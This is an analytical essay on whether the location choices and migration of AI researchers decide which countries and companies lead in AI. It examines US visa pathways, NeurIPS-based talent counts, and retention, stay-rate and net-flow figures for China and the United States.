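# Where AI researchers choose to work and how far it decides which countries and companies lead in AI

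## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI researchers develop new methods or models in artificial intelligence. Many earn a first degree in one country and a doctorate in another, then choose among universities and companies that compete across borders to hire them. Writers on technology policy often claim that these choices help determine which states and companies build the most capable AI systems. If they are right, the national loyalties, moral convictions and family ties of a fairly small profession affect the balance of power between countries.

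The claim comes in stronger and weaker forms. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) makes a strong one in its title. In the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston write that scientists, engineers and founders determine "which countries lead". In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang say the contest between the United States and China over AI models is "essentially a proxy competition for talent" because elite researchers drive the advances. That may well be true, but chips, electricity and money drive the advances too, and Ma and Yang themselves count energy and chips among the fields of competition, so their argument does not justify the word "essentially". Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, makes the more modest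 claim that human capital matters in geopolitics alongside hardware and algorithms.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. American companies lead now. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reports that in early December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47. The size of the gap depends partly on the tests used. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed much of its test set in late October, and Qi points out that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, though he thinks the new tests are better.

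### Five premises

Anyone who holds that researchers' preferences and migration shape who leads in AI has to hold all of the following:

1. A small, scarce group of researchers moves the frontier.
2. A country or company gains mainly from the researchers who work inside it.
3. Where researchers work depends partly on their own national ties and values.
4. Policy and events can change those choices.
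5. The resulting shifts are large enough, beside compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models) and money, to change who leads.

Premise 1 contains two claims, that the group is small and that it is scarce. A few people may do most of the pioneering work in a field while many others could do the same work a few months later, and then it would matter little where those few lived. In early weather forecasting by computer, according to *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a small group of talented researchers in universities and agencies across the world set the pace. One of them, the Swedish meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby, returned to Stockholm in 1947 after two decades in the United States, and in 1954 his group ran routine computer forecasts some months before the American services did. His move seems to have put Sweden ahead of the United States in routine forecasting.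 But Sweden also had BESK, for a short time the fastest computer in the world, so the episode does little to separate the effect of talent from that of compute.

Premise 2 has a problem, because research results spread across borders. A paper posted in Paris can be read in Beijing the same day, so the country where a discovery is made has no monopoly on it. The *AI Talent Report*, from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, makes the related point that scientific progress is ultimately a public good and that the United States can benefit from AI built abroad. That point is about living standards, however, and a benefit that every country shares doesn't change the ranking. If location matters to the ranking, it must be because of what doesn't get into papers, namely the unpublished craft of training large models and the researchers' daily labour.

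There is some reason to think such craft exists. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart (2026) studied the people behind the papers of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They describe contributors with past American affiliations, most of whom are now in China, as carrying methods from the American research system with them. Affiliations show only where people went, so the claim that they brought particular methods is an inference, though a reasonable one. If it is correct, China gained when these people arrived, as premise 2 predicts, and the United States had trained them without keeping the gain.

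Pay, colleagues, access to compute and a partner's job all affect where a researcher works, and premise 3 claims only that national ties and values also have some influence. How much influence they can have depends on the researcher's options. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, said in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, whereas by 2025 China offered plenty of work at the forefront. So a Chinese graduate's move to California in 2016 is weaker evidence of her attachment to either country than the same move today by a graduate with a good offer from Beijing.

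Another possibility is that researchers move to countries that already lead in AI. If they go where the best models are, their location is an effect of a country's position and does nothing to produce it. The number of researchers in a country would still rise and fall with its success, so it could be mistaken for a cause.

Premise 4 doesn't distinguish between changes in what researchers want and changes in the options they have. A student who stays in Shanghai because an American consulate refused her a visa may still want to move to the United States. Ma and Yang give two likely reasons why more Chinese graduates now stay in China: jobs are easier to find in the country's booming AI industry, and tighter American visa rules make it harder to leave. Both could apply even if graduates' preferences haven't changed.

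Migration is only one way a country's supply of researchers changes. The Council of Economic Advisers names three: universities train people, people enter or leave the country, and workers with the right training switch into or out of AI. A country that loses researchers abroad may therefore replace them at home. This bears on premise 5, the hardest of the five to settle because it compares the sizes of effects. Stanford HAI argues that export controls and investment in computing cannot by themselves answer the challenge of China's home-trained researchers. If that is right, talent matters, but a plausible change in where researchers live might still matter less than a plausible change in compute.

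### Two senses of "nationality preference"

"Nationality preference" can mean a researcher's preference for one country over another, either as a place to live or as a country they want to help succeed. It can also mean that a state or employer favors researchers of one nationality when it gives out visas, grants, security clearances or jobs. The two are easy to confuse because both affect where researchers work.

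Many recent government policies affect where researchers work. Between 2018 and 2022 the US government ran the China Initiative, a programme against foreign interference and the theft of intellectual property. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) recounts how the programme investigated Chinese researchers working in the United States. The initiative drew heavy criticism. Other policies apply to foreigners in general. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes how the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire researchers from abroad, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants.

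A government's actions can change where a researcher prefers to work. Suppose that a Chinese-born professor in Ohio, after a year under investigation, takes a chair in Hangzhou. Someone counting departures would record that he preferred China, although he may have had no such preference before the investigation. A state may also make the reverse mistake, crediting its recruitment programme with the return of someone who was homesick and would have come anyway.

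Researchers do not always support the country they live in. One may like living in California but hope that China's AI industry does better, while another may be devoted to the United States but refuse on moral grounds to work for its armed forces. Premise 3 includes both "national ties and values" because the two can conflict, and either can decide a researcher's career.

### Countries and companies

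The AI power balance is the relative ability of states or companies to build and use frontier models. Comparing companies' ability to build them is fairly simple, since the company with the best model leads. Comparing states is harder because the leading models come from companies. The usual method is to credit each model to the country of the organisation that built it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, uses this method. By its index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average.

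The method gives odd results when applied to people. A British researcher who works at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and has never lived in America adds to the American lead. Premise 2 leaves open whether Britain gains from her presence, because its phrase "a country or company" implies that the two always coincide. If she moves to Google's offices in California, neither Google's position nor America's changes under this method. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic slightly shifts the balance between companies but not the balance between countries. One who leaves OpenAI for Moonshot AI in Beijing shifts both.

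The researchers' nationality is a separate question. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, can describe an American strength "built on Chinese talent" without contradiction.

The leading company changes much more often than the leading country. Artificial Analysis reported that in late October 2026 Google's best model scored 50 on the new index, eight points behind Anthropic's. By 18 November Google had released four models in seven weeks, and the latest scored 61 and ranked third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Recruitment doesn't work that quickly, so swings of this kind probably have more to do with release dates than with staff. Still, the three American companies were within three points of one another in December, so a modest advantage in people could plausibly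 decide which of them is first. It would take a much larger advantage to close the eighteen-point gap between Anthropic and the best Chinese model. Premise 5 is therefore easier to believe of companies than of countries.

A country can also be strong in depth without having the best model. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier labs with a changing group of dozens of capable Chinese labs. When a researcher moves from one of those Chinese labs to another, China still has that researcher, and it can withstand the decline of any single lab. A country with only three top labs would be hurt more if one of them lost its best people, unless they went to the other two.

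### The usual career, and the American visas along it

Most AI researchers begin with a bachelor's degree in computer science, mathematics or engineering. They commonly then spend four to six years on a doctorate, publishing at conferences and often interning at a company for a summer or two. After that, they take a post at a university or in a company laboratory. *The First Compute Arms Race* notes that today's leading AI researchers are often in private industry. However, OpenAI has also hired researchers just out of high school, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

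AI researchers mostly choose a country at two points, when they pick a doctoral programme and when they take a first job. KrASIA reports that Yang Zhilin, for example, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and then returned to China, where he started Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Chinese companies now try to recruit people who are choosing a first job. Ant Group and the video platform Kuaishou, among others, have set up booths at NeurIPS, the large annual machine-learning conference, to attract returnees.

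Foreign researchers in the United States also pass through a series of legal statuses during this career, and successive administrations have changed the terms. Doctoral students usually enter on an F-1 student visa, which requires them to persuade a consular officer that they intend to go home afterwards. On graduating, they can apply for Optional Practical Training, which lets them work in their field for up to a year. A 2016 rule let graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics add two more years. They then usually need an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled work, for which the employer has to petition. Congress allows companies 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, including 20,000 reserved for holders of advanced American degrees, and applicants far outnumber places in most years. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the limit, so a new graduate can be surer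 of a visa at Berkeley than at a nearby start-up.

An H-1B visa ordinarily lasts three years, and the holder can renew it once. Unlike students, H-1B holders may openly seek permanent residence, the "green card". Their employers usually sponsor them, although researchers with strong records can petition for themselves. American law sorts applicants into "preference categories", which rank them mainly by qualification and are unrelated to either sense of nationality preference. People from any one country may normally take no more than seven per cent of the year's places. The government goes by country of birth, so a researcher born in India or China can wait years longer than a Canadian with the same record. Until the green card arrives, H-1B holders need a sponsor to stay, and those who resign generally have sixty days to find another employer, change their status or leave the country.

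## Who counts as a top AI researcher, and of which country

Most analysts who count AI talent treat the country where a researcher took a first degree as the country of origin, because few researchers publish their birthplace or citizenship. Green-card rules go by country of birth instead. Researchers can also be classified by the country where they work now or the country where their employer has its headquarters, and the two often differ. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute, ran the best-known count of AI talent until it closed in 2025. In its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, someone who works for the Chinese company Tencent in the United States has the United States as current country and China as headquarters country.

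The country of a researcher's first degree is a decent guide to where they grew up, because only about 8 per cent of bachelor's students in OECD countries come from abroad, according to *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study of the AI workforce by the European think tank Interface. The share is 4 per cent in the United States and under half a per cent in India, but 18 per cent in Britain and as much as 28 per cent in Australia and New Zealand, so the first degree is a worse guide in those last three countries. It also fails for some famous researchers. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project and co-founded the company World Labs, grew up in Sichuan but counts as American by this measure because she took her first degree at Princeton.

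Counting researchers by citizenship gives different results from counting them by first degree. The Council of Economic Advisers used citizenship and found that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates from American universities. A Chinese citizen with an American bachelor's degree is foreign in that count but American in a first-degree count. A Tsinghua graduate who became a US citizen in 2010 is American by citizenship but still "Chinese-origin" by first degree. "Chinese-origin" therefore describes where someone studied at about twenty, and it is weak evidence of the national ties that premise 3 is about.

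### The ResNet paper

All four criteria are hard to apply to the paper on deep residual learning, or ResNet, one of the most influential in the field. Kaiming He took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate in Hong Kong, then wrote the paper with three colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. He is now a tenured professor at MIT and also holds a post at Google DeepMind. Before ResNet, adding layers to a neural network past a certain depth made its results worse. ResNet introduced shortcuts that add the input of a few layers, unchanged, to their output, so that those layers need to learn only a correction. This made networks with more than a hundred layers practical. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of an article by Damien Ma, reports that *Nature* found ResNet to be this century's most cited research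 and that its central idea is now in nearly every generative AI model.

ResNet is a Chinese paper if judged by where its authors worked and an American one if judged by who employed them. The Stanford Review, a student publication, judges by employer. It credits the paper to "an American company's outpost" and argues that Chinese universities were mostly adapting American methods at the time. A Chinese official could just as fairly describe ResNet as the work of Chinese-trained people in Beijing. Lists of AI models raise the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based, so a single model can count for two countries. Applying this rule to ResNet would still require deciding whether the institution was the laboratory in Beijing or the company near Seattle.

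A headcount today puts Kaiming He in the United States by both workplace and employer. That is right for predicting where his next ideas will appear, but it misstates where ResNet came from. Premise 2 concerns what a country gains from the people working inside it, so workplace is the most directly relevant measure. Origin mainly shows which country's universities supplied the people.

### How the NeurIPS count works

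Counts of NeurIPS authors go back at least to Joy Dantong Ma's work at MacroPolo. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reports that in 2009 she found about 100 authors with first degrees from China, 14 per cent of the total, and in 2018 nearly 1,000, about a quarter.

MacroPolo's two full editions started from the papers accepted at NeurIPS, which took 1,428 of 6,614 submissions in 2019 and 2,671 of 10,411 in 2022. MacroPolo randomly sampled 175 papers for the first edition and 186 for the second, and looked up every author on them, 675 people in the first and 867 in the second. Its staff used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to record each author's undergraduate university, graduate university and current institution, the country of each, the location of the employer's headquarters, and whether the author was still a graduate student.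 If an author listed several affiliations, they used the one in the email address on the paper. They based graduate education on the highest degree, finished or in progress, so someone with a master's from Tsinghua who was studying for a doctorate at Stanford had an American graduate education. They counted Hong Kong as part of China, and Britain separately from Europe.

Each author then counts once towards a country's share. The ranking of institutions instead covers all accepted papers, with one point per paper split equally among its authors. A paper by one author at Tsinghua and one at Stanford gives each university half a point.

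MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 per cent, about what a random sample of 186 items would have. The calculation therefore seems to treat each paper as one observation, which is sensible because co-authors tend to work in the same place. With a margin that wide, differences of two or three points between editions mean little.

MacroPolo identified top researchers by acceptance at one conference, NeurIPS, rather than by citations, because citation counts reward survey papers and groups can inflate them by citing each other. It noted that studies based on citations usually credit China with a larger share of AI research, especially when they set a low threshold. Most reviewing at NeurIPS is double-blind, which limits bias over names and nationalities, and authors don't have to attend, so a refused visa doesn't remove anyone from the count.

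The label "top" is less reliable. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) calls the authors roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers, a figure that resembles the conference's acceptance rate, but that rate describes only papers. A student who ran a few experiments for someone else's paper counts as much as the person who had the idea, and a large laboratory that submits thirty papers will have some of its weaker members among the authors. Ma and Yang call the authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, an odd description of more than 25,000 people. MacroPolo said it took no side on whether elite researchers matter more than a large body of ordinary engineers, but it chose to count elite researchers on the premise that they are the most likely to make breakthroughs. The count therefore assumes premise 1 and can't be evidence for it.

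### The 2025 edition

Ma and Yang present their study for the Carnegie Endowment, published by its China centre, as the successor to MacroPolo's tracker. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced as many of them as they could instead of taking a small random sample. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that they took career histories from OpenReview, where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and researchers enter their own education and jobs. AI coding tools processed the data and people checked the results. This left 10,280 researchers, 40 per cent of the total, with complete records of both their undergraduate and graduate education.

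| Conference and count | Authors traced | Origin: China | Origin: US | Work: China | Work: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Sheehan and Zhuang, from MacroPolo's data | 675 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 867 | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2022, Carnegie Endowment | about 3,150 | 46% | 20% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025, The Economist | nearly 4,000 | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

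China overtook the United States as a workplace for NeurIPS authors between 2022 and 2025, as its share rose from 27 to 41 per cent and the American share fell from 46 to 34 per cent. *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a report in the Korean-American newspaper 헤럴드경제 미주판, lists 4,174 of these researchers in China in 2025, 3,514 in the United States, 706 in Europe, 487 in South Korea, 312 in Britain and 271 in Singapore.

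A sample of 10,280 has less chance error than one of 867, but its researchers selected themselves by filling in their profiles. If people in some countries do this more carefully than people in others, a larger sample will not correct the shares. The Economist's count is a useful check because the magazine returned to MacroPolo's approach and drew 600 papers at random. The same country leads there, but the rest of the world has 31 per cent of the researchers, against 25 per cent in the Carnegie figures. Relying on complete profiles therefore seems to slightly raise the shares of China and the United States, especially China's. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since The Economist gives the shares who work in Chinese and American *organisations*, and a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could be counted under either country.

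The two rows for 2022 must come from samples of different sizes. According to 헤럴드경제, Ma and Yang's Carnegie comparison for that year includes 1,460 researchers with Chinese first degrees. If they made up 46.3 per cent of the sample, it had about 3,150 people, compared with MacroPolo's 867. The larger sample puts the American share of workplaces four points higher than MacroPolo's does. The share therefore fell by twelve points in three years when measured from Ma and Yang's baseline, but by eight when measured from MacroPolo's.

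It is uncertain whether the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees has risen since 2022. Ma and Yang report a rise of four points, and their counts imply that it went from about 32 to about 36 per cent. But MacroPolo's sample put the share at 38 per cent in 2022, according to KrASIA, which would make 36 per cent a slight fall. The Economist puts it at 35 per cent for 2025, equal to the share with American first degrees. The current level looks more certain, with Chinese and American universities each supplying a little over a third of America's NeurIPS authors.

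A country's share of authors can fall while its number of authors grows. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the untraced authors resemble the others, the number of authors working in the United States rose by half or more over those three years, while the number in China roughly tripled. So the figures show faster growth in China, but they aren't evidence that researchers are leaving the United States in large numbers. Retention rates and net flows would measure that.

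### Do doctoral students count as working?

MacroPolo's editions include graduate students in their totals, though its staff marked who they were. Sheehan and Zhuang, one of whom worked on the original tracker, describe the people behind its 2019 figures as "studying or working" at American or Chinese institutions. Ma and Yang write that they used the same methodology, and the workplaces at the top of their ranking are universities, so a doctoral student at Peking University presumably counts as working in China, and one at Stanford in the United States.

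Whether students are counted could affect which country leads. According to Digital Science figures quoted by The Economist, 47 per cent of China's active AI researchers are students, against about 30 per cent in the West. Removing those proportions from the Carnegie counts leaves about 2,200 researchers in China and 2,460 in the United States, which puts America ahead again. The calculation is crude, because the proportions come from a much wider population than NeurIPS authors, and the true share of students at the conference is probably higher for both countries. Still, it shows that China's lead of 660 people is small enough to depend on whether students are counted.

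There is a decent case for including doctoral students. They do much of the experimental work in machine learning and often write the papers, and many will work in company laboratories within a few years. But a student's location is less settled than an employee's. A Chinese student in her second year at Berkeley, for example, may not yet have decided which country to work in.

### Smaller elites and larger workforces

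NeurIPS picks a few of its accepted papers for oral presentation. In 2022 there were 190, a little under 2 per cent of submissions, and MacroPolo traced all 955 authors, so its figures for this group have no sampling error. The United States was still by far the most common place for them to work. MIT Technology Review (2024), reporting on the 2022 edition of MacroPolo's study, gives China as the country of origin of 26 per cent of researchers and the United States 28 per cent. Those shares fit the oral papers rather than the full sample, where China had 47 per cent. China's share by origin was thus almost half lower among oral-paper authors than in the full sample, and the American share was higher.

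MacroPolo's *The Talent*, an earlier study, also found a gap between who was trained in China and who worked there. Few authors of oral papers worked at Chinese institutions, but people with Chinese first degrees made up a significant part of the teams that wrote them. Both findings describe the conference before China's surge in numbers. China's universities and companies have changed so much since 2022 that the old shares of oral papers are a poor guide to 2026. Among all authors, a nineteen-point American lead has become a Chinese lead of more than six points, and the top 2 per cent has probably shifted towards China as well.

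The elite could also be defined as first authors. In machine learning the first author is normally the person who did most of the work, while the senior researcher who runs the group is listed last. The Economist counted 2,152 first authors in China in 2025 and 1,810 in the United States, the first year in which China had more than either America or Europe. The national figures add up to about 5,760, nearly one for every paper at the conference, so sampling error hardly matters. The Economist's five-point lead for China among all authors is less certain, because it comes from a sample of 600 papers and has a margin of error of about six points if each paper is treated as an independent observation. However, first authors are disproportionately students, so counting them favours the country with more students.

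Counts of AI researchers that look beyond a single conference differ widely. Digital Science, cited by 凤凰网, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* says China has more than America, Britain and Europe combined, though still fewer per head than the West. Zhang (2025), in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*, reports a similar Chinese total from a different study, 52,000 in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. But the article's headline says China is still narrowing a gap, which implies an American figure above 52,000, more than three times Digital Science's. Stanford HAI, whose category also includes developers, likewise finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country. Since Digital Science and Zhang's source nearly agree about China, they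 must differ mostly in whom they count as an American AI researcher. I would not build any argument on the 51,000 to 14,000 comparison alone.

Europe looks stronger in data on jobs than in data on papers. Interface used a language model to identify some 1.6 million AI professionals in 84 countries from public professional profiles collected by the firm Revelio Labs. It sorted them into three tiers: people in AI-related but non-technical roles, software and data professionals, and "AI researchers and engineers" who develop, apply or study deep learning. Germany alone has more than 17,000 in the last group, whereas Ma and Yang traced 706 NeurIPS authors in all of continental Europe. The Netherlands has the EU's highest concentration per head. The United States has the most in absolute numbers, by a narrowing margin. China is missing because few people there use the platforms the profiles come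 from, so the data can't show which of the two countries leads. The sorting is also rough, since the language model agreed with human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles.

Comparing Interface's data with the conference figures shows how much the mix of nationalities depends on the level of selection. People with Chinese degrees make up 7.7 per cent of AI professionals in the United States but over a third of NeurIPS authors there. Indian-trained people make up 19 per cent of the American AI workforce and more than 16 per cent of the worldwide one (without China), but only 4 per cent of NeurIPS authors took a first degree in India. A policy that cut off Indian engineers would therefore hurt different parts of the American industry than one that cut off Chinese researchers.

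### Researchers who stop publishing

Every count based on papers misses people who no longer write them. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities produced one on their own. Yet Google, in seventh place, is the only company in the top ten of the 2025 NeurIPS ranking of institutions. In 2022 Google was first, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. The companies that train the most expensive models also disclose the least about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their leading models or how long they trained them.

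In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists and compared those who joined one of six large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) with those who took tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, the company group's research output had fallen by about 57 per cent relative to the university group's, and its output of AI papers by about 46 per cent. The economists estimate that some 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result, but warn that this figure is too high if people publish more than usual just before a move in order to be hired.

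Their study also shows that having a paper accepted at a conference, which puts a researcher into a talent count, makes her more likely to drop out of later counts by moving to one of the six companies. ICLR, another leading AI conference, publishes its rejected submissions along with the referees' scores, so the economists could compare accepted authors with rejected ones whose papers had similar ratings. Acceptance raised the chance of such a move by roughly 4.5 to 6.7 percentage points in the second and third years afterwards.

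The missing papers could distort the comparison between countries. If a quarter of them would have gone to NeurIPS, all written by people working in the United States, that would add about 260 papers with perhaps 1,150 authors. China's lead among all NeurIPS authors is about 1,640 if the traced ones are typical, so it would shrink by more than half but survive. These assumptions are generous to the United States, but the six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the data come from before the boom in large language models, so the number of missing papers may well be larger now.

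The Economist reports that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and that China's practice of releasing models openly may encourage company researchers to publish too. Both would raise China's share in counts based on conference papers, even if its number of researchers stayed the same.

### Names on staff lists

Researchers missing from the conferences sometimes appear in lists of who built a model or joined a laboratory. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named eleven new researchers. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that all eleven were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven were born in China. The Economist reported that half of the laboratory's staff were from China, according to a leaked list. The magazine also examined 483 contributors to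 OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

Those figures conflict less than they seem to. Metz and Tan counted birthplaces and The Economist counted degrees, so a researcher born in Shanghai with only American degrees would count in the first figure but not the second. The GPT-5 list also includes marketing, design and leadership staff, which lowers the share. Zuckerberg's eleven were recruits prominent enough to announce, and in a group that small one person changes the share by nine percentage points. Looser evidence comes from 凤凰网, which reports that when OpenAI presented an image model by livestream in April 2026, Chinese social media users concluded that at least half of the young Asian researchers around Sam Altman were of Chinese descent. Descent is a fifth criterion, and it doesn't show where anyone was born or studied, or which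 passport they hold.

The Hoover Institution traced 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven foundational papers and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to the company's R1 model had a foreign degree. Both findings can hold because an affiliation can be a visiting year or an internship, and the core group is smaller than the full list of authors. DeepSeek could have assembled most of its authors, and all of R1's core contributors, from people who took their degrees in China, whereas Meta's new laboratory could not have opened with the same team if its recruits had been unable to enter the United States.

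## Staying, leaving and returning

A headcount shows where researchers work in a given year, but not whether a country trained them itself or hired them from abroad. A government that wants more researchers needs different policies in each case. Analysts use retention rates, stay rates and net flows to tell the two apart. News reports often treat these measures as interchangeable, although they are calculated from different groups of people and can move in opposite directions.

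### What each rate measures

Let O be the number of researchers who took a first degree in a country, W the number who work there now, and H the number who did both. Then O − H researchers have left, W − H have come from abroad, and

- retention rate = H ÷ O
- net flow = (W − H) − (O − H) = W − O

The people who stayed at home cancel out of the net flow, which is simply the number of researchers a country employs minus the number it produced. The stay rate concerns a different group, the foreigners whom a country's universities trained:

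- stay rate after k years = foreign graduates of a given year who are still in the country k years later ÷ all foreign graduates of that year

Take a Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua, a doctorate from Stanford and a job at Google in California. She lowers China's retention rate, raises the American stay rate, adds one to America's net flow and subtracts one from China's. She doesn't affect America's retention rate, because she didn't take her first degree there.

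In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ma and Yang report that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. They put retention at 89 per cent in the United States and 69 per cent in China. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures and the number of traced NeurIPS authors who work in each country.

| Traced NeurIPS authors, 2025 | China | United States |
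|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree there (O) | 5,903 | 1,369 |
| Work there (W) | 4,174 | 3,514 |
| Both (H) | about 4,070 | about 1,220 |
| Came from abroad (W − H) | about 100 | about 2,300 |
| Left (O − H) | about 1,830 | about 150 |
| Retention rate (H ÷ O) | 69% | 89% |
| Net flow (W − O) | −1,729 | +2,145 |

So China can employ more of these researchers than the United States does and still have a net loss, because it produced more than four times as many as the United States did. The table also shows that only about 100 of China's 4,174 researchers took a first degree elsewhere (between 70 and 130, given rounding in the retention rate), compared with about two thirds of America's. Net flows across all countries must add up to zero, so the rest of the world together had a net loss of 416.

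Ma and Yang write that the United States "saw a net gain" in 2025, but the figure is a balance over whole careers, not that year's migration. A professor who left Beijing in 1995 counts as much as a student who left in 2024, so America's balance could stay positive for many years after people stopped arriving. It is therefore a poor guide to where people are choosing to work now.

The same study found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. About 1,830 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2025 sample worked outside China, so a ratio of 30 implies at most about sixty American-origin researchers in China. The same reasoning gives at most about fourteen in the 2022 sample that Ma and Yang use, which has about 3,150 people. With numbers that small, a few people can change the ratio a lot. Some of the American-origin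 researchers in China are presumably Chinese citizens who took a first degree in America and went home.

A country's retention rate can rise while its net flow worsens. Suppose a country produces 100 researchers, keeps 60 and attracts 5 from abroad. Its retention rate is 60 per cent and its net flow is −35. Ten years later it produces 200, keeps 140 and attracts 10. Its retention rate has risen to 70 per cent and its workforce has grown from 65 to 150, but its net flow has worsened to −50.

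Something like this probably happened to China between 2022 and 2025. Its retention rate rose from 57 to 69 per cent, and its net loss fell from about 19 to 17 per cent of all NeurIPS authors, but there were far more authors in 2025. If papers at the 2022 conference had as many authors on average as those in MacroPolo's sample, the conference had at most about 12,400 authors, and China's net loss was at most about 2,400 people. Seventeen per cent of the 25,677 authors in 2025 is about 4,300. If the traced authors are typical, more Chinese-origin researchers now work abroad than before, even though a smaller proportion of them do.

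A country can also have a high retention rate without having a strong position in AI. South Korea keeps 77 per cent of its researchers, second only to the United States, but has just 487 of the traced authors. Europe keeps 60 per cent. India kept almost none of its researchers in 2019 and a fifth in 2022, according to MacroPolo, and remains a large exporter of them. The rate also counts researchers who didn't want to leave together with those who couldn't.

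### Why China's share rose

Since so few foreigners work in China, the share of all researchers who work there is roughly the share who come from China multiplied by the share of those who stay:

- 2022: 0.46 × 0.57 = 0.26
- 2025: 0.57 × 0.69 = 0.39

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports the published shares as 27.1 and 40.6 per cent. People who came from abroad account for the missing point or so in each year.

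To see how much each factor contributed to the rise, multiply its change by the average value of the other:

- more researchers from China: 0.11 × 0.63 = 0.069
- more of them staying: 0.12 × 0.515 = 0.062

The total is 0.131, so the two factors contributed about half each. The split depends a little on which factor changes first in the calculation. Retention accounts for 52 per cent of the rise if the origin share changes first, and 42 per cent if retention does.

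The split is much the same over a longer period. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 37 per cent of NeurIPS 2019 authors with Chinese first degrees were at Chinese institutions and 56 per cent at American ones. Retention rose by about twenty percentage points in the three years to 2022 and by twelve in the three years after. The 2019 figure is based on only about 180 people and could be wrong by seven points either way, but the rise clearly began well before the recent excitement over Chinese models.

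Neither change alone would have put China ahead. If China had still retained only 57 per cent in 2025, it would have had about 3,470 of the traced authors, slightly fewer than the 3,514 in the United States, which would probably also have gained many of the people China failed to keep. If retention had been 69 per cent but only 46 per cent of authors had come from China, about a third of all authors would have worked in China and about 38 per cent in the United States, assuming that researchers of each origin were still split between countries in the same proportions.

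The two halves have different causes. The first half comes from Chinese universities, and American visa rules can do little about it. According to 凤凰网, China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States 500,000. Nine of the ten universities that supplied the most first degrees among 2025 authors were Chinese. Tsinghua supplied 4 per cent of those first degrees, and MIT, the leading American university, supplied 1 per cent. Premises 3 and 4, if they apply to these figures at all, apply to the second half, retention, where people choose between countries or find that they can't.

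Retention can rise without anyone changing their plans to stay or leave. Suppose a researcher in Hefei who used to send her papers to Chinese journals starts submitting to NeurIPS, perhaps because her university now rewards it. She adds one to both China's origin count and its count of retained researchers, though she never thought of moving. The figures cannot distinguish researchers like her from graduates who turned down a place at Berkeley.

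### Foreign doctorates who stay in the United States

Stay rates reflect individual choices more closely because they follow people who have already moved to the country. The best AI-specific figures date back to 2019, when CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, collected career data on 2,000 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at American universities. About 90 per cent of the foreigners took a first job in the United States, and more than 80 per cent stayed for at least five years. The stay rate was above 90 per cent for people from China, India, Iran and Taiwan and about 75 per cent for Europeans. Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China.

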